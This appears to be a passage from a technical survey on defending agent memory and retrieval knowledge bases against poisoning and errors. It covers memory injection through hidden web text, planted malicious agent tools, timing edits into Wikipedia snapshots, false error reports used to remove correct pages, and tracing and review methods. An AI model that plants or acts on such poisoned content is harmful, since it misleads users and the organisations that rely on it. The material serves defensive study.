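TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a scenario that the security company Forcepoint constructed to illustrate this. An assistant reads a web page about travel disruption, where text hidden from human readers names "ABC Travel Support" as the official provider for emergency bookings. The assistant saves this as a fact about how the user's organisation handles travel. A month later, the user's flight is cancelled, and the assistant recommends ABC Travel Support. By then, the web page is no longer in the model's context, and nothing in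 the saved note shows that it came from hidden text.

This case is hypothetical. In experiments, a related method called MINJA used ordinary queries to plant false records in memory. It succeeded in planting them more than 95% of the time and achieved the attacker's goal more than 70% of the time. A later paper pointed out that these tests used idealised conditions.

Forcepoint proposes storing each memory with its source, source type, a risk score and a note of whether the user confirmed it. Phrases such as "from now on" and mentions of companies new to the assistant would raise the score. If a new memory contradicts an old one, the assistant would ask the user before saving it. These checks could catch the ABC Travel Support memory. They would be less likely to catch a wrong backup period from the company's own wiki, which is a familiar source and contains no suspicious phrases. The contradiction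 check would help only if the assistant had already saved the correct period.

### ConsistencyGate

Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, designed a check that decides whether to admit each new memory. It is mainly meant to catch a model's own mistakes, such as recording that Alice graduated in 2015 when the conversation gave 2012. A language model reads a candidate fact m and some context c, then rates how well the context supports the fact, from 0 for a contradiction to 1 for full support. The system asks K times and averages the ratings:

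p̂(m | c) = (1/K) Σₖ sₖ

The system saves a fact if its average rating is at least a threshold τ. The recommended settings are K = 5 and τ = 0.7. Ratings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8 average 0.76, so the system would save the fact.

Zhang and Li tested the gate on three sets of facts, each half true and half false:

- **MemContam** has 2,000 facts that a language model generated from five short texts, such as a recipe and a spacecraft log.
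- **LoCoMo-Contam** has 50 true facts from ten very long conversations and 50 copies with one detail changed, such as Sweden to Germany.
- **MSC-Contam** has 41 true facts about speakers in shorter conversations, such as their jobs, and 41 altered copies.

For the two conversation sets, they first put the true facts into memory without passing them through the gate. They then gave the gate each true or false statement, and it retrieved related memories as context. The table shows results with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B, calculated from the published rates.

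| Test set | True facts saved | False facts saved |
|---|---|---|
| MemContam | 1,000 of 1,000 (100%) | about 12 of 1,000 (1%) |
| LoCoMo-Contam | 29 of 50 (58%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |
| MSC-Contam | 38 of 41 (93%) | 22 of 41 (54%) |

The paper uses "recall" for the share of true facts saved, which was 58% on LoCoMo-Contam and 93% on MSC-Contam. The gate detected 70% of false facts on LoCoMo-Contam and 46% on MSC-Contam. The nearly perfect result on MemContam is a poor guide to normal use, because the texts were short and clear and the same model had generated the errors. Zhang and Li treat that result as an upper bound.

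Refusing 42% of true facts is a serious drawback. If 10 of 1,000 candidate facts were false, a gate with the LoCoMo-Contam error rates would block 7 of them and refuse about 416 true ones. Llama 3.3 70B, a stronger model, did somewhat better, saving 34 of the 50 true facts and 8 of the 50 false ones.

Zhang and Li attribute the refusals to facts that the conversations only implied or spread over many turns, since the gate's prompt requires explicit support. A refusal did no harm in the test because the true fact was already in memory, but an agent in normal use would permanently lose the refused fact.

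The gate is a grounding check applied to memories instead of answers, so it would probably admit "3 days" if its context were the corrupted runbook. Using older memories as context could catch the error, but only if they contain the right period, as they always did in the conversation tests. If the false period is saved first, the gate would tend to reject the correct one later. Forcepoint's contradiction check would at least ask the user, but the user would have to know which period is right.

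### Copies that outlive their source

Suppose the company discovers the false 3-day period and corrects or deletes the runbook page. By then, other programs may have made copies of it:

| Copy | Why it survives | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Search index | holds the old passage and its embedding | re-index the page |
| Cache | returns stored passages or answers until they expire | clear the cache |
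| Summary in another document | is a separate text in different words | rewrite it from the corrected page |
| Agent's saved note | is in a store that the wiki doesn't control | find and delete the note |
| Script that deletes old backups | contains the number but no link to the page | find and change the code |

The index and the cache are fairly easy to fix because the company knows where they are and can rebuild them. The other copies are harder to find because a search for "3 days" would miss a summary that gives the period as 72 hours, or a script that contains only the number 3. Deleting the page also removes the text an investigator could compare with these copies.

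Context Hub's false manuals show how a copy can spread. Once a developer saves the altered CLAUDE.md to the project's shared history, everyone who downloads the project gets it, and so do their coding agents. Removing the false manual from Context Hub would not change those copies.

Agents can also copy corrupted material themselves. *EVOMAL* (2026) studied coding agents that write tools, save them in a library and reuse them. When the researchers planted malicious tools, the agents used them as templates for new ones. The libraries ended up with 4.9 to 9.0 times as many malicious tools as the researchers had planted, and the copies could keep spreading after someone removed the originals. The planted tools contained hidden attack code rather than false facts, but an agent could presumably also copy code that lacks a certificate check from one program to the next.

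A thorough clean-up therefore needs a record of which notes, summaries and programs came from the corrupted page. Without one, the company could delete every note and summary its agents have written since the page changed and have the agents start again from the corrected wiki. But this would destroy many true notes and leave the backup script running.

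## Signatures, provenance records and tracing a false answer to its source

A provenance record shows where a text came from, who changed it and when. If a knowledge base lists a company's backup retention period as 90 days, the record can show whether that number came from the person in charge of backups or from a stranger, but not whether it is correct. When an answer turns out to be wrong, the record also helps an investigator find the edit that caused it.

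### Hashes, signatures and version records on one page

Suppose a company protects its wiki page about backups with a hash, a digital signature and a version record. The system recomputes the hash before indexing the page. The editor's software makes the signature by combining the page's hash with a private key, a secret number that only the editor holds. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that this editor approved exactly this text. The version record keeps every earlier version, with its author and time.

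| Event | Hash check | Signature check | Version record |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder changes 90 to 9 in the stored file | fails | fails | has no entry for the change |
| The intruder also replaces the recorded hash | passes | fails | has no entry for the change |
| An employee with valid access changes 90 to 9 | passes, because the wiki records a new hash | passes | shows the employee's name and both numbers |
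| An intruder uses the employee's account and key | passes | passes | names the wrong person |
| The company adopts a new period and nobody updates the page | passes | passes | shows only that the page is old |

Hashes and signatures stop an intruder who has no signing key, but not an employee who has one. Only the version record helps against such an employee, provided someone reads it.

The US National Security Agency recommends signing trusted revisions and tracking provenance for data that AI systems use. Some evidence suggests that such checks work against outsiders. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested a hash manifest, a list of the hashes of approved documents, in a system that answers questions about building rules. Excluding every document missing from the list was the most effective defence in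 the test. It stopped all planted passages from reaching the model directly.

The attack still sometimes succeeded because the software also builds a graph of the things that documents mention and writes short descriptions of them. Planted claims reached the model through those descriptions. The wording of a legitimate amendment that wasn't on the list also reached the model this way, in 14 of 16 measurable cases. The filter can't distinguish a false new document from a real amendment, and the harm of excluding the real one was hidden here because its wording got through anyway. A system should therefore check documents before it builds indexes, summaries or anything else from them.

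Hashes are also hard to use on material from the open web, which changes for harmless reasons. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) compared a 2018 download of an image dataset with the same links in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, although websites often just resize or re-encode their images. Publishing hashes also doesn't guarantee that anyone checks them. For each of two face datasets that came with hashes, only one of the six most popular download scripts verified them.

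### An insider with a signing key

Patil, who designed RAGShield, states the limit of signatures as a formal proposition. Let D be any defence that checks signatures but not content, and let A be an insider with a valid signing key. Then

ASR(A, D) = ASR(A, no defence)

where ASR is the attack success rate. Patil proves this in three steps:

1. The insider takes a genuine page and changes a number in it.
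2. The insider signs the altered page with their own key.
3. The defence finds a valid signature and admits the page.

The argument is correct but narrow. It applies only when one valid signature from the insider is enough to change the page. If only the backup team can sign the backup page, far fewer employees can carry out the attack. The proposition also covers only whether the attack works. Signatures may still discourage some people from trying, because they tie the false number to a named employee.

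*SMSR* (2026), which deals with agents' saved memories, argues the opposite. It presents a theorem that no fixed filter can guarantee protection if it sees only a memory's content and the current question, because an attacker can always write fluent text that the filter accepts. Taken literally, this is too strong, since a filter that rejected everything would stop every attack, but a useful filter has to accept something. The practical conclusion is that a system should record the source of a memory when it saves it, which agrees with Forcepoint's proposal.

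### Trust weights, second approvers and schedules

A system can use provenance to decide how much weight to give a page. RAGShield weights each source by trust when it works out the majority value for a number. Truth discovery estimates a source's reliability from its claims, but a company can set the weights itself from what it knows about each page's role. If a signed policy gives 90 days and has a weight of 5, and four old team pages give 30 days and have a weight of 1 each, 90 days wins by 5 to 4.

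The same weights would help an attacker who edited the policy, because the false number would then outweigh four correct pages. Trust weights therefore concentrate the risk in a few documents, which is an improvement only if the company guards those documents more closely than the rest. Another option is to give the model the trust information and leave the weighting to it. The construction-regulation paper cites J. Liang and colleagues (2026), who found that a simple credibility annotation was the most effective defence they tested.

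For the most important pages, the company could require valid signatures from two people before the system accepts a change. Patil's proof would then no longer work for an insider with one key. Both signatures have to cover the hash of the same version, or the author could change the number after the colleague had approved it. The colleague also has to notice the number, and a signature can't show whether they did.

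Some facts normally change on a schedule, and RAGShield uses a calendar to flag changes at other times. New US tax amounts, for example, are normally announced in October or November and take effect on 1 January, and the poverty guidelines come out in January or February. An attacker can get around the calendar by waiting until November. RAGShield also flags documents that refer to an outdated tax year. In a test of 100 attacks, these checks alone stopped 22, mostly attacks that substituted the previous year's values.

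Most company policies change because someone made a decision, so a wiki could require every new retention period to link to the record of the decision behind it. An edit from 90 days to 9 with no link would then stand out, even if the editor was authorized to change the page.

### Delaying new edits

A system can also wait before it indexes an edit, so that people have time to revert it. Wikipedia publishes a snapshot of itself twice a month without such a delay, and many AI developers use these snapshots instead of the live site. A snapshot that captures a false edit keeps it permanently, even though volunteers may remove the edit from the live page within minutes.

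Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could predict when this would happen. Several programs copy the articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace. If a program reached an article five hours into the last snapshot, it will probably reach it about five hours into the next one. In symbols, the expected time for article i is

tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (tᵢ,prev − t₀,prev)

where t₀ is the start of the new snapshot and the two terms in brackets are the corresponding times for the previous one. Most predictions were within about 30 minutes of the researchers' best estimate of the true time. Volunteers take more than an hour to make about 32% of their reversals, so an edit placed shortly before the expected time has a fair chance of getting into the snapshot.

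The researchers estimated that an attacker could get false text into the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles, accounting for edits made too late and edits that volunteers revert too soon. *PoisonedRAG* cites this figure. For 35 other languages, the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. The researchers made no edits themselves, for ethical reasons.

The estimate isn't a forecast of a real attack, because it ignores the editing limits and bans that would stop anyone from changing so many articles, and it uses the timing that worked best in hindsight. But it also allows only one attempt per article and is based on how quickly volunteers revert the edits they catch. Tests with planted errors suggest that a plausible wrong year can stay in an article for weeks, so someone who wanted to corrupt one particular fact might not need to time the edit.

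Carlini and colleagues proposed two remedies. Wikipedia could copy articles in random order over 24 hours, which they calculated would protect 89.5% of articles if volunteers take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism. It could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. In their data, 50% of reversals were completed within five minutes and 90% within a day.

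Those percentages leave out false edits that nobody reverts. A delay helps only if someone checks the edit before the delay ends, and a company wiki may have no patrollers. A delay also holds back corrections. If an employee fixes a false 9-day period, an agent will keep reading the old number for another day unless the system lets trusted editors skip the wait.

### Tracing a reported answer

These controls are imperfect, so some false edits will reach users. Tracing methods are designed to find the passages responsible when that happens. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) counts 64 papers mainly about attacks, but only four mainly about protecting or repairing the knowledge base. Two of those four present tracing methods, and both come from the same research group.

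Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, introduced RAGForensics. Its input is a question and the wrong answer that a user reported, such as "How long do we keep backups?" and "9 days". It then works as follows:

1. Retrieve the five passages that best match the question.
2. Ask a language model whether each passage tries to lead a reader to the reported answer, whether or not that answer is correct.
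3. Remove the passages marked "yes" and search again.
4. Stop after finding five passages marked "no".

In tests on three datasets with three attacks, using 50 wrong answers for each combination, RAGForensics classified 97.4% to 99.6% of the passages correctly. It missed at most 3.2% of the planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the genuine ones.

It did much worse against attacks that make a system refuse to answer. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) later found in *Who Taught the Lie?* that it missed 61% to 80% of the planted texts from four such attacks on Natural Questions. They attribute this to instructions in the planted texts that mislead the model doing the checking.

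Their replacement, RAGOrigin, takes the same input but measures how each passage affects a model. It ranks all the passages by similarity to the question and has the model answer from the top five, then from each following group of five. It stops when the share of groups that produce the reported wrong answer falls to half. If an attacker planted five texts and they rank as the top five, the model gives the wrong answer from the first group but not from the second, so the search ends with ten candidates.

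RAGOrigin then gives each candidate passage u a responsibility score:

RS(u) = [ES(u) + SC(u) + GC(u)] / 3

ES is the similarity between the embeddings of the passage and the question. SC measures how well a small model can predict the question after reading the passage, and GC measures how well it can predict the wrong answer after reading the passage and the question. The system puts the three measures on a common scale, then uses k-means to split the candidates into two groups. It identifies the group with the higher average score as the source of the wrong answer.

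On Natural Questions and HotpotQA, RAGOrigin was 97% to 100% accurate against nine attacks, including those that make the system refuse to answer. It also worked on a knowledge base of 16.7 million texts. Tracing one answer took about two seconds on a machine with eight GPUs and cost at most $0.0004 in model fees. The group reports a similar time and cost for RAGForensics.

RAGOrigin would flag some passage even if none were false, because k-means always makes two groups here. RAGOrigin therefore suggests asking the model the question again without any documents. If the model gives the same wrong answer, the error probably came from its training. This test correctly identified 97% of such errors. It wouldn't distinguish an attack from an honest but outdated page, though that hardly matters to someone who just wants to find the wrong page.

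These attacks all added new texts. Tracing should also work on many in-place edits, because a page that gives 9 days clearly supports the answer "9 days". A deleted exception is harder to trace. If the assistant wrongly answers "90 days" for a customer under a legal hold, RAGForensics could flag every page that correctly gives 90 days as the general rule. Someone would have to check those pages' version records to find the one that lost its exception.

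Version records are useful after any trace. Both methods remove the passages they identify as the source of a false answer, but a wiki can restore the previous version and keep the rest of the page. The record also names the account that made the edit, so an investigator can check its other edits. Restoring the page doesn't correct the copies that agents have made of it.

### The need for a report

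RAGForensics and RAGOrigin both start from an answer that somebody already knows or suspects is wrong. Their accuracy figures therefore measure how well they trace such an answer to its source, and can't be compared with the recall of a detector that searches for unknown errors. An employee who believes the 9-day period won't report it, and an agent that acts on it may delete the backups before anyone sees the number.

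Popular questions have an advantage, because one report can be enough. Suppose each person who sees the false answer has a 2% chance of recognising and reporting it. If their decisions are independent, the chance of at least one report from n people is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

That is 64% for 50 people but only 10% for five. Errors on rarely used pages could therefore last a long time, and company wikis have many such pages.

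An attacker could also file a false report, claiming that the correct answer, 90 days, is an error. RAGForensics instructs its model to ignore whether the answer is true, so it would probably trace the supposed error to the correct page and remove that page. Zhang, Xin and colleagues acknowledge that RAGOrigin has the same weakness and recommend that a person verify the result.

A newer method doesn't need a report. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, describe TRACE, which examines the retrieved passages before the model answers. For each token xᵢ in a passage, it calculates

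Influence(xᵢ) = ‖∇ log P(y | x)‖

TRACE measures how strongly a small change in a token's embedding would affect the probability of the phrase "Yes, the answer is:". It ignores punctuation, common words and words from the question, and keeps influential words or phrases that recur in several passages. It then replaces the original phrase with each of these in turn and repeats the calculation. If influential words still recur, TRACE raises an alarm, and those words often reveal the attacker's chosen answer.

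With balanced settings, TRACE caught 88% of PoisonedRAG attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of clean questions. If one question in 100 were under attack, only about one alarm in 16 would be real. With more sensitive settings, Chen and colleagues compared TRACE with RAGForensics on three small models. TRACE caught 95% to 100% of the attacks in 1 to 9 seconds per question, while RAGForensics caught 85% to 99% in 5 to 17 seconds. The comparison doesn't include false alarm rates. TRACE also needs access to the model's internals, so it can't be used with most commercial models.

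TRACE looks for agreement among passages, so it can raise a false alarm when genuine passages agree. Its false alarm rate was 39% on 17 questions where at least three genuine passages supported the right answer. In the balanced setting, it considers a phrase only if the phrase recurs in four of the five passages, so a single edited page that gives 9 days would not raise an alarm.

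## What human reviewers catch and what review costs

In most of the checks described so far, software flags a passage and a person decides whether it is false. That person may also miss the error, as happened with the planted errors that survived on Wikipedia, and there may be more flags than anyone has time to read.

### Experts and lay readers

*DeepFact* tested specialists who had published research in the field they were checking. They judged sentences in AI-written reports that answered questions they had proposed. Among these sentences, the researchers hid 143 that they already knew to be true or false, including 120 with a planted error such as a reversed cause or a missing qualifier. The specialists knew that their full pay depended on hidden tests, but they judged only 60.8% of the 143 correctly. Someone who rejected every sentence would have scored 84%. The specialists must have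 accepted at least 33 of the 120 errors, even if they wrongly rejected every true sentence.

Doctors did better on shorter texts. In *MEDEC*, Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2024) had two doctors check 569 clinical notes. The notes came from a set in which about half had one planted error, such as a wrong diagnosis or drug. The doctors were right about whether a note contained an error 80% and 72% of the time. When they also had to identify the sentence, their accuracy was 66% and 67%. In the notes from real hospitals, each error had to contradict at least two other parts of the note, so a careful reader could find it without other records. A wrong backup period on a wiki page, however, often contradicts nothing else on the page.

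Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, paid lay readers online to check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. The readers, who could search the web, were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote, while an AI checker with a search engine scored 87.7%.

Professional editing lets errors through as well. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, 2026) classifies mistakes that newspapers corrected after publication, including wrong units and wrongly converted Japanese characters. When tested on artificial errors of the same kinds, GPT-5.4 had an F1 score of only 52% at marking the wrong words.

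Reviewers may also not know when they have missed something. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes introduced defects. They readily noticed a defect when it made a visible check fail, but when every check passed, they often missed the defect and remained highly confident. A false backup retention period is like a defect that passes every check, because nothing fails until someone needs a backup that no longer exists.

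### AI help and over-trust

AI assistance can improve these results considerably. The specialists in *DeepFact* first judged the sentences alone, then saw an AI agent's verdicts and reasons and could revise their own. They corrected 32 wrong verdicts and changed only 4 right ones to wrong, which raised their accuracy to 80.4%. After two more rounds with stronger agents, they reached 90.9%, though some of the later gain may have come from rereading the same reports.

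Radiologists in another experiment were much easier to mislead. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 of them mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten ratings were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the rating was wrong, the accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%, and that of inexperienced ones from 80% to 20%. One likely reason for the difference is that the specialists in *DeepFact* judged each claim before seeing the AI's answer and then read its evidence.

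Jain and colleagues tested what to show raters, using 280 sentences on which their AI checker had low confidence. Showing only search results and quotations raised raters' accuracy from 71% to 79% where the AI was right, and made no significant difference where it was wrong. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, but did worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), showing people the model's two best answers similarly raised their accuracy by 17 points where the model was right, with no significant gain where it was wrong.

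AI assistance can still help reviewers who sometimes trust it too much. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of court cases, reviewers with an AI assistant caught most of its mistakes and gained more from its correct advice than they lost by following its wrong advice. *CANDY* (2025) found that help from GPT-4o improved people's judgments of Chinese news claims more than web search did, and that the two together worked best.

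The right kind of help can also change as reviewers improve. In a later round of Jain and colleagues' experiments, more practised raters were right 82.7% of the time without help. Evidence alone no longer improved their accuracy on the difficult sentences, and adding the AI's verdict and confidence lowered it. So when a wiki page is flagged, showing the reviewer the signed policy and the page's history is probably safer than showing a label such as "94% likely false".

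### What a user's report is worth

Users also review a knowledge base when they complain about an answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured how much a complaint helps a model repair an error. They took 500 difficult questions, mostly about code, mathematics and logic, and had Gemini 3 Flash plant four kinds of error in good answers:

- **Causality inversion** swaps cause and effect, for example by claiming that higher interest rates forced inflation up.
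- **Crucial omission** deletes a detail that the answer needs to be correct or safe.
- **Entity swap** replaces a name, number or software library with a related one.
- **Logic reversal** inverts a condition, such as allowing an installation only if the user is not an administrator.

The same model wrote three simulated complaints about each error. One gave the correction, one described the problem without correcting it, and one was just something like "Wrong." A model then revised the answer with or without a complaint. The table shows how many percentage points each type of complaint added to the share of errors that Gemini 3 Flash fixed.

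| Planted error | Gives the correction | Describes the problem | Says only "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causality inversion | +10.6 | +6.3 | −5.2 |
| Crucial omission | +9.9 | +10.6 | +6.2 |
| Entity swap | +9.7 | +9.4 | +5.6 |
| Logic reversal | +7.0 | +10.2 | +6.1 |

The last two columns are based on about 100 questions per error type, so small differences between them mean little. The loss of 5.2 points could be chance, or a bare "wrong" may have led the model to change something that was already right. Elsewhere, the paper reports a smaller average gain from describing the problem, 6.3 points. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, benefited more, fixing 81% of its errors with the full correction, up from 49%.

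The paper's title calls feedback a signal that language models "can not detect", which is true of only a minority of these errors. Gemini fixed 86% of them without any complaint, because it could often work out the right answer. It couldn't work out a company's backup period. A report that said only "wrong" would give it reason to doubt the page, but it would need the correct period to repair the page. *Feedback Adaptation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also found that blank or vague feedback made corrections much less effective, and concluded that a correction needs an explicit answer that the system can retrieve.

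LLM judges can also fail to recognize a good correction. Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at cases where only the revision written with feedback had fixed the error. When they asked a stronger Gemini model which revision was better, it chose the fixed one just 55% of the time, and it often chose the one with better style instead. A company that lets an LLM judge decide whether to accept users' corrections could therefore reject many that are right.

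Because the complaints were simulated, the experiment doesn't show how often users notice errors. The researchers also collected negative feedback from real conversations, and a model judged that only 48% of it would improve the answer for other users. The rest concerned personal preferences rather than facts, such as wanting a vegan version of a pasta recipe.

### The arithmetic of rare errors

Suppose a knowledge base has a million passages, of which 100 are corrupted, and a detector has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. It flags 90 of the corrupted passages and 1% of the 999,900 clean ones, which is 9,999. In general, the share of flags that are real is

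precision = rπ / [rπ + f(1 − π)]

where r is recall, f is the false positive rate and π is the share of passages that are corrupted. Here, precision is 90/10,089, or 0.9%. At five minutes per flag, a reviewer would need about 840 hours, or 21 working weeks, to get through them.

The table shows what happens if the false positive rate is lower, or if the company screens only 20,000 passages that agents retrieve often or that lead to actions with serious consequences.

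| Passages screened | Recall | False positive rate | Real flags | False flags | Share real | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 90% | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 841 hours |
| All | 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% | 91 hours |
| All | 50% | 0.1% | 50 | 1,000 | 5% | 87 hours |
| 20,000, with 2 corrupted | 90% | 1% | 2 | 200 | 0.9% | 17 hours |
| 20,000, with 40 corrupted | 90% | 1% | 36 | 200 | 15% | 20 hours |

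The third row is more realistic than the second, since a stricter threshold usually also lowers recall. The last two rows differ in where the errors are. Honest mistakes are probably spread across the collection, so 20,000 passages would contain about 2 of the 100 errors. An attacker has more reason to choose pages that many agents read. In both cases, nobody checks the other 980,000 passages.

Five minutes is a reasonable estimate for checking a simple fact. Jain and colleagues' raters averaged between 2.4 and 4.6 minutes per sentence, depending on the experiment. Harder claims take much longer. *DeepFact* required more than 400 expert-hours for 944 claims, or about 25 minutes each. At that rate, reviewing the 10,089 flags would take about 4,200 hours.

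A second, slower automatic check could shorten the queue. The verification agent in *DeepFact* cost $1.16 per claim with GPT-4.1. Its published scores imply that it rejected about 79% of unsupported claims and 12% of supported ones. If its mistakes were unrelated to the first detector's, it would cut the queue to about 71 real flags and 1,200 false ones, at a cost of $11,700. Reviewing those flags would take just over 100 hours. But this agent searches public sources, so it wouldn't help with private facts.

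Better recall can also add more to reviewers' time than to the computing bill. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer caught 71 of them for about four cents each, but it wrote 512 comments. At five minutes per comment, a person would need 43 hours to find those 71 errors. The 11 systems he tested caught 93 errors between them and wrote 3,641 comments, many of them presumably duplicates. Some comments that didn't match a planted error may have identified real flaws in the original papers, but Litvak didn't check. A person who read every comment would still not have learned of the seven errors that all the systems missed, which were all deletions.

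The reviewers' mistakes matter more when real errors are rare. If they wrongly confirmed 5% of the 9,999 false flags, they would "correct" about 500 true passages, five times as many as were corrupted. Requiring a source for every correction should prevent most of this damage.

Reviewers also tend to miss more errors when errors are rare. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images. When only 10% of the images showed one, the students missed 51.1% of them. Majority votes among seven students did even worse, because voting makes a group less accurate when its members are usually wrong. If p is the chance that one person is right, a majority of three is right with probability

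p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

which is lower than p whenever p is between 0 and 0.5. Cell images aren't text, but under 1% of the flags in the wiki example are real, so the pressure to dismiss them would be at least as strong.

Epping and colleagues reduced the misses by mixing in test images with known answers and telling people how they had done. This worked better when half of the test images were positive instead of a fifth. A company could add known false passages to the review queue, which would also let it measure how many errors its reviewers catch. Long sessions may cause a different bias. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), readers judging news became less accurate after about 30 items and increasingly answered "fake". That pattern comes from few people, since participants averaged only about two judgments each.

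### Random audits

A random audit doesn't depend on a detector. Reviewers check a random sample of passages and use the result to estimate how many are wrong in the whole collection. If they find no errors in n passages, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below p, provided that

(1 − ps)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or roughly n ≥ 3/(ps)

where s is the share of errors that the reviewers recognise.

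| Error rate to rule out | Sample if reviewers recognise every error | Time at five minutes each | Sample if they recognise 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 25 hours | 430 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 250 hours | 4,300 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 2,500 hours | 43,000 |

An audit of 300 passages can show whether outdated pages are common, but it is almost useless for finding a few planted errors. If 3 of the 300 are wrong, the best estimate of the error rate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2% to 2.9%. If 100 passages in a million are corrupted, a sample of 300 has a 97% chance of containing none of them. The company could truthfully report that fewer than 1% of its passages are wrong while every planted error remained in place.

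### Dividing the work

Reviewing only flagged passages saves reviewers' time but leaves the errors the detector missed uncorrected. Jain and colleagues accepted their AI checker's verdict when it was confident and sent the other 280 of the 1,918 sentences to human raters. Overall accuracy rose from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when the raters also saw the AI's evidence. The published rates imply that about 125 of the AI's 236 mistakes were in sentences it was confident about, so no person would have checked them.

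Reviewing some unflagged items as well reduces this problem. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the review of US food-assistance payments. When the simulated AI missed more errors than in the main scenario, 17 jurisdictions reached their target if staff reviewed only flagged cases, compared with 25 if staff also reviewed unflagged ones. Flagged cases got no second review, so the first reviewer's mistakes remained. In a knowledge base, reviewing unflagged entries would catch common errors much more often than rare planted ones.

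Expert sign-off suits facts that could cause serious harm if wrong, such as drug doses and deletion rules. Checking 500 such facts four times a year, at five minutes each, would take about 170 hours. To reduce the risk that the expert approves a number because it looks plausible, the company could ask the expert "How long do we keep backups, and what are the exceptions?" before showing the page. Software could then compare the answer with the text, which might also reveal a deleted exception. Sign-off doesn't cover facts nobody thought to list for review, or changes made between reviews.

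User reports cost little to collect, and users can draw on knowledge that is unavailable to any detector. A useful report form would ask for the correct value and a source. Reports still miss errors on rarely read pages, errors that users believe, and errors in answers that no person sees.
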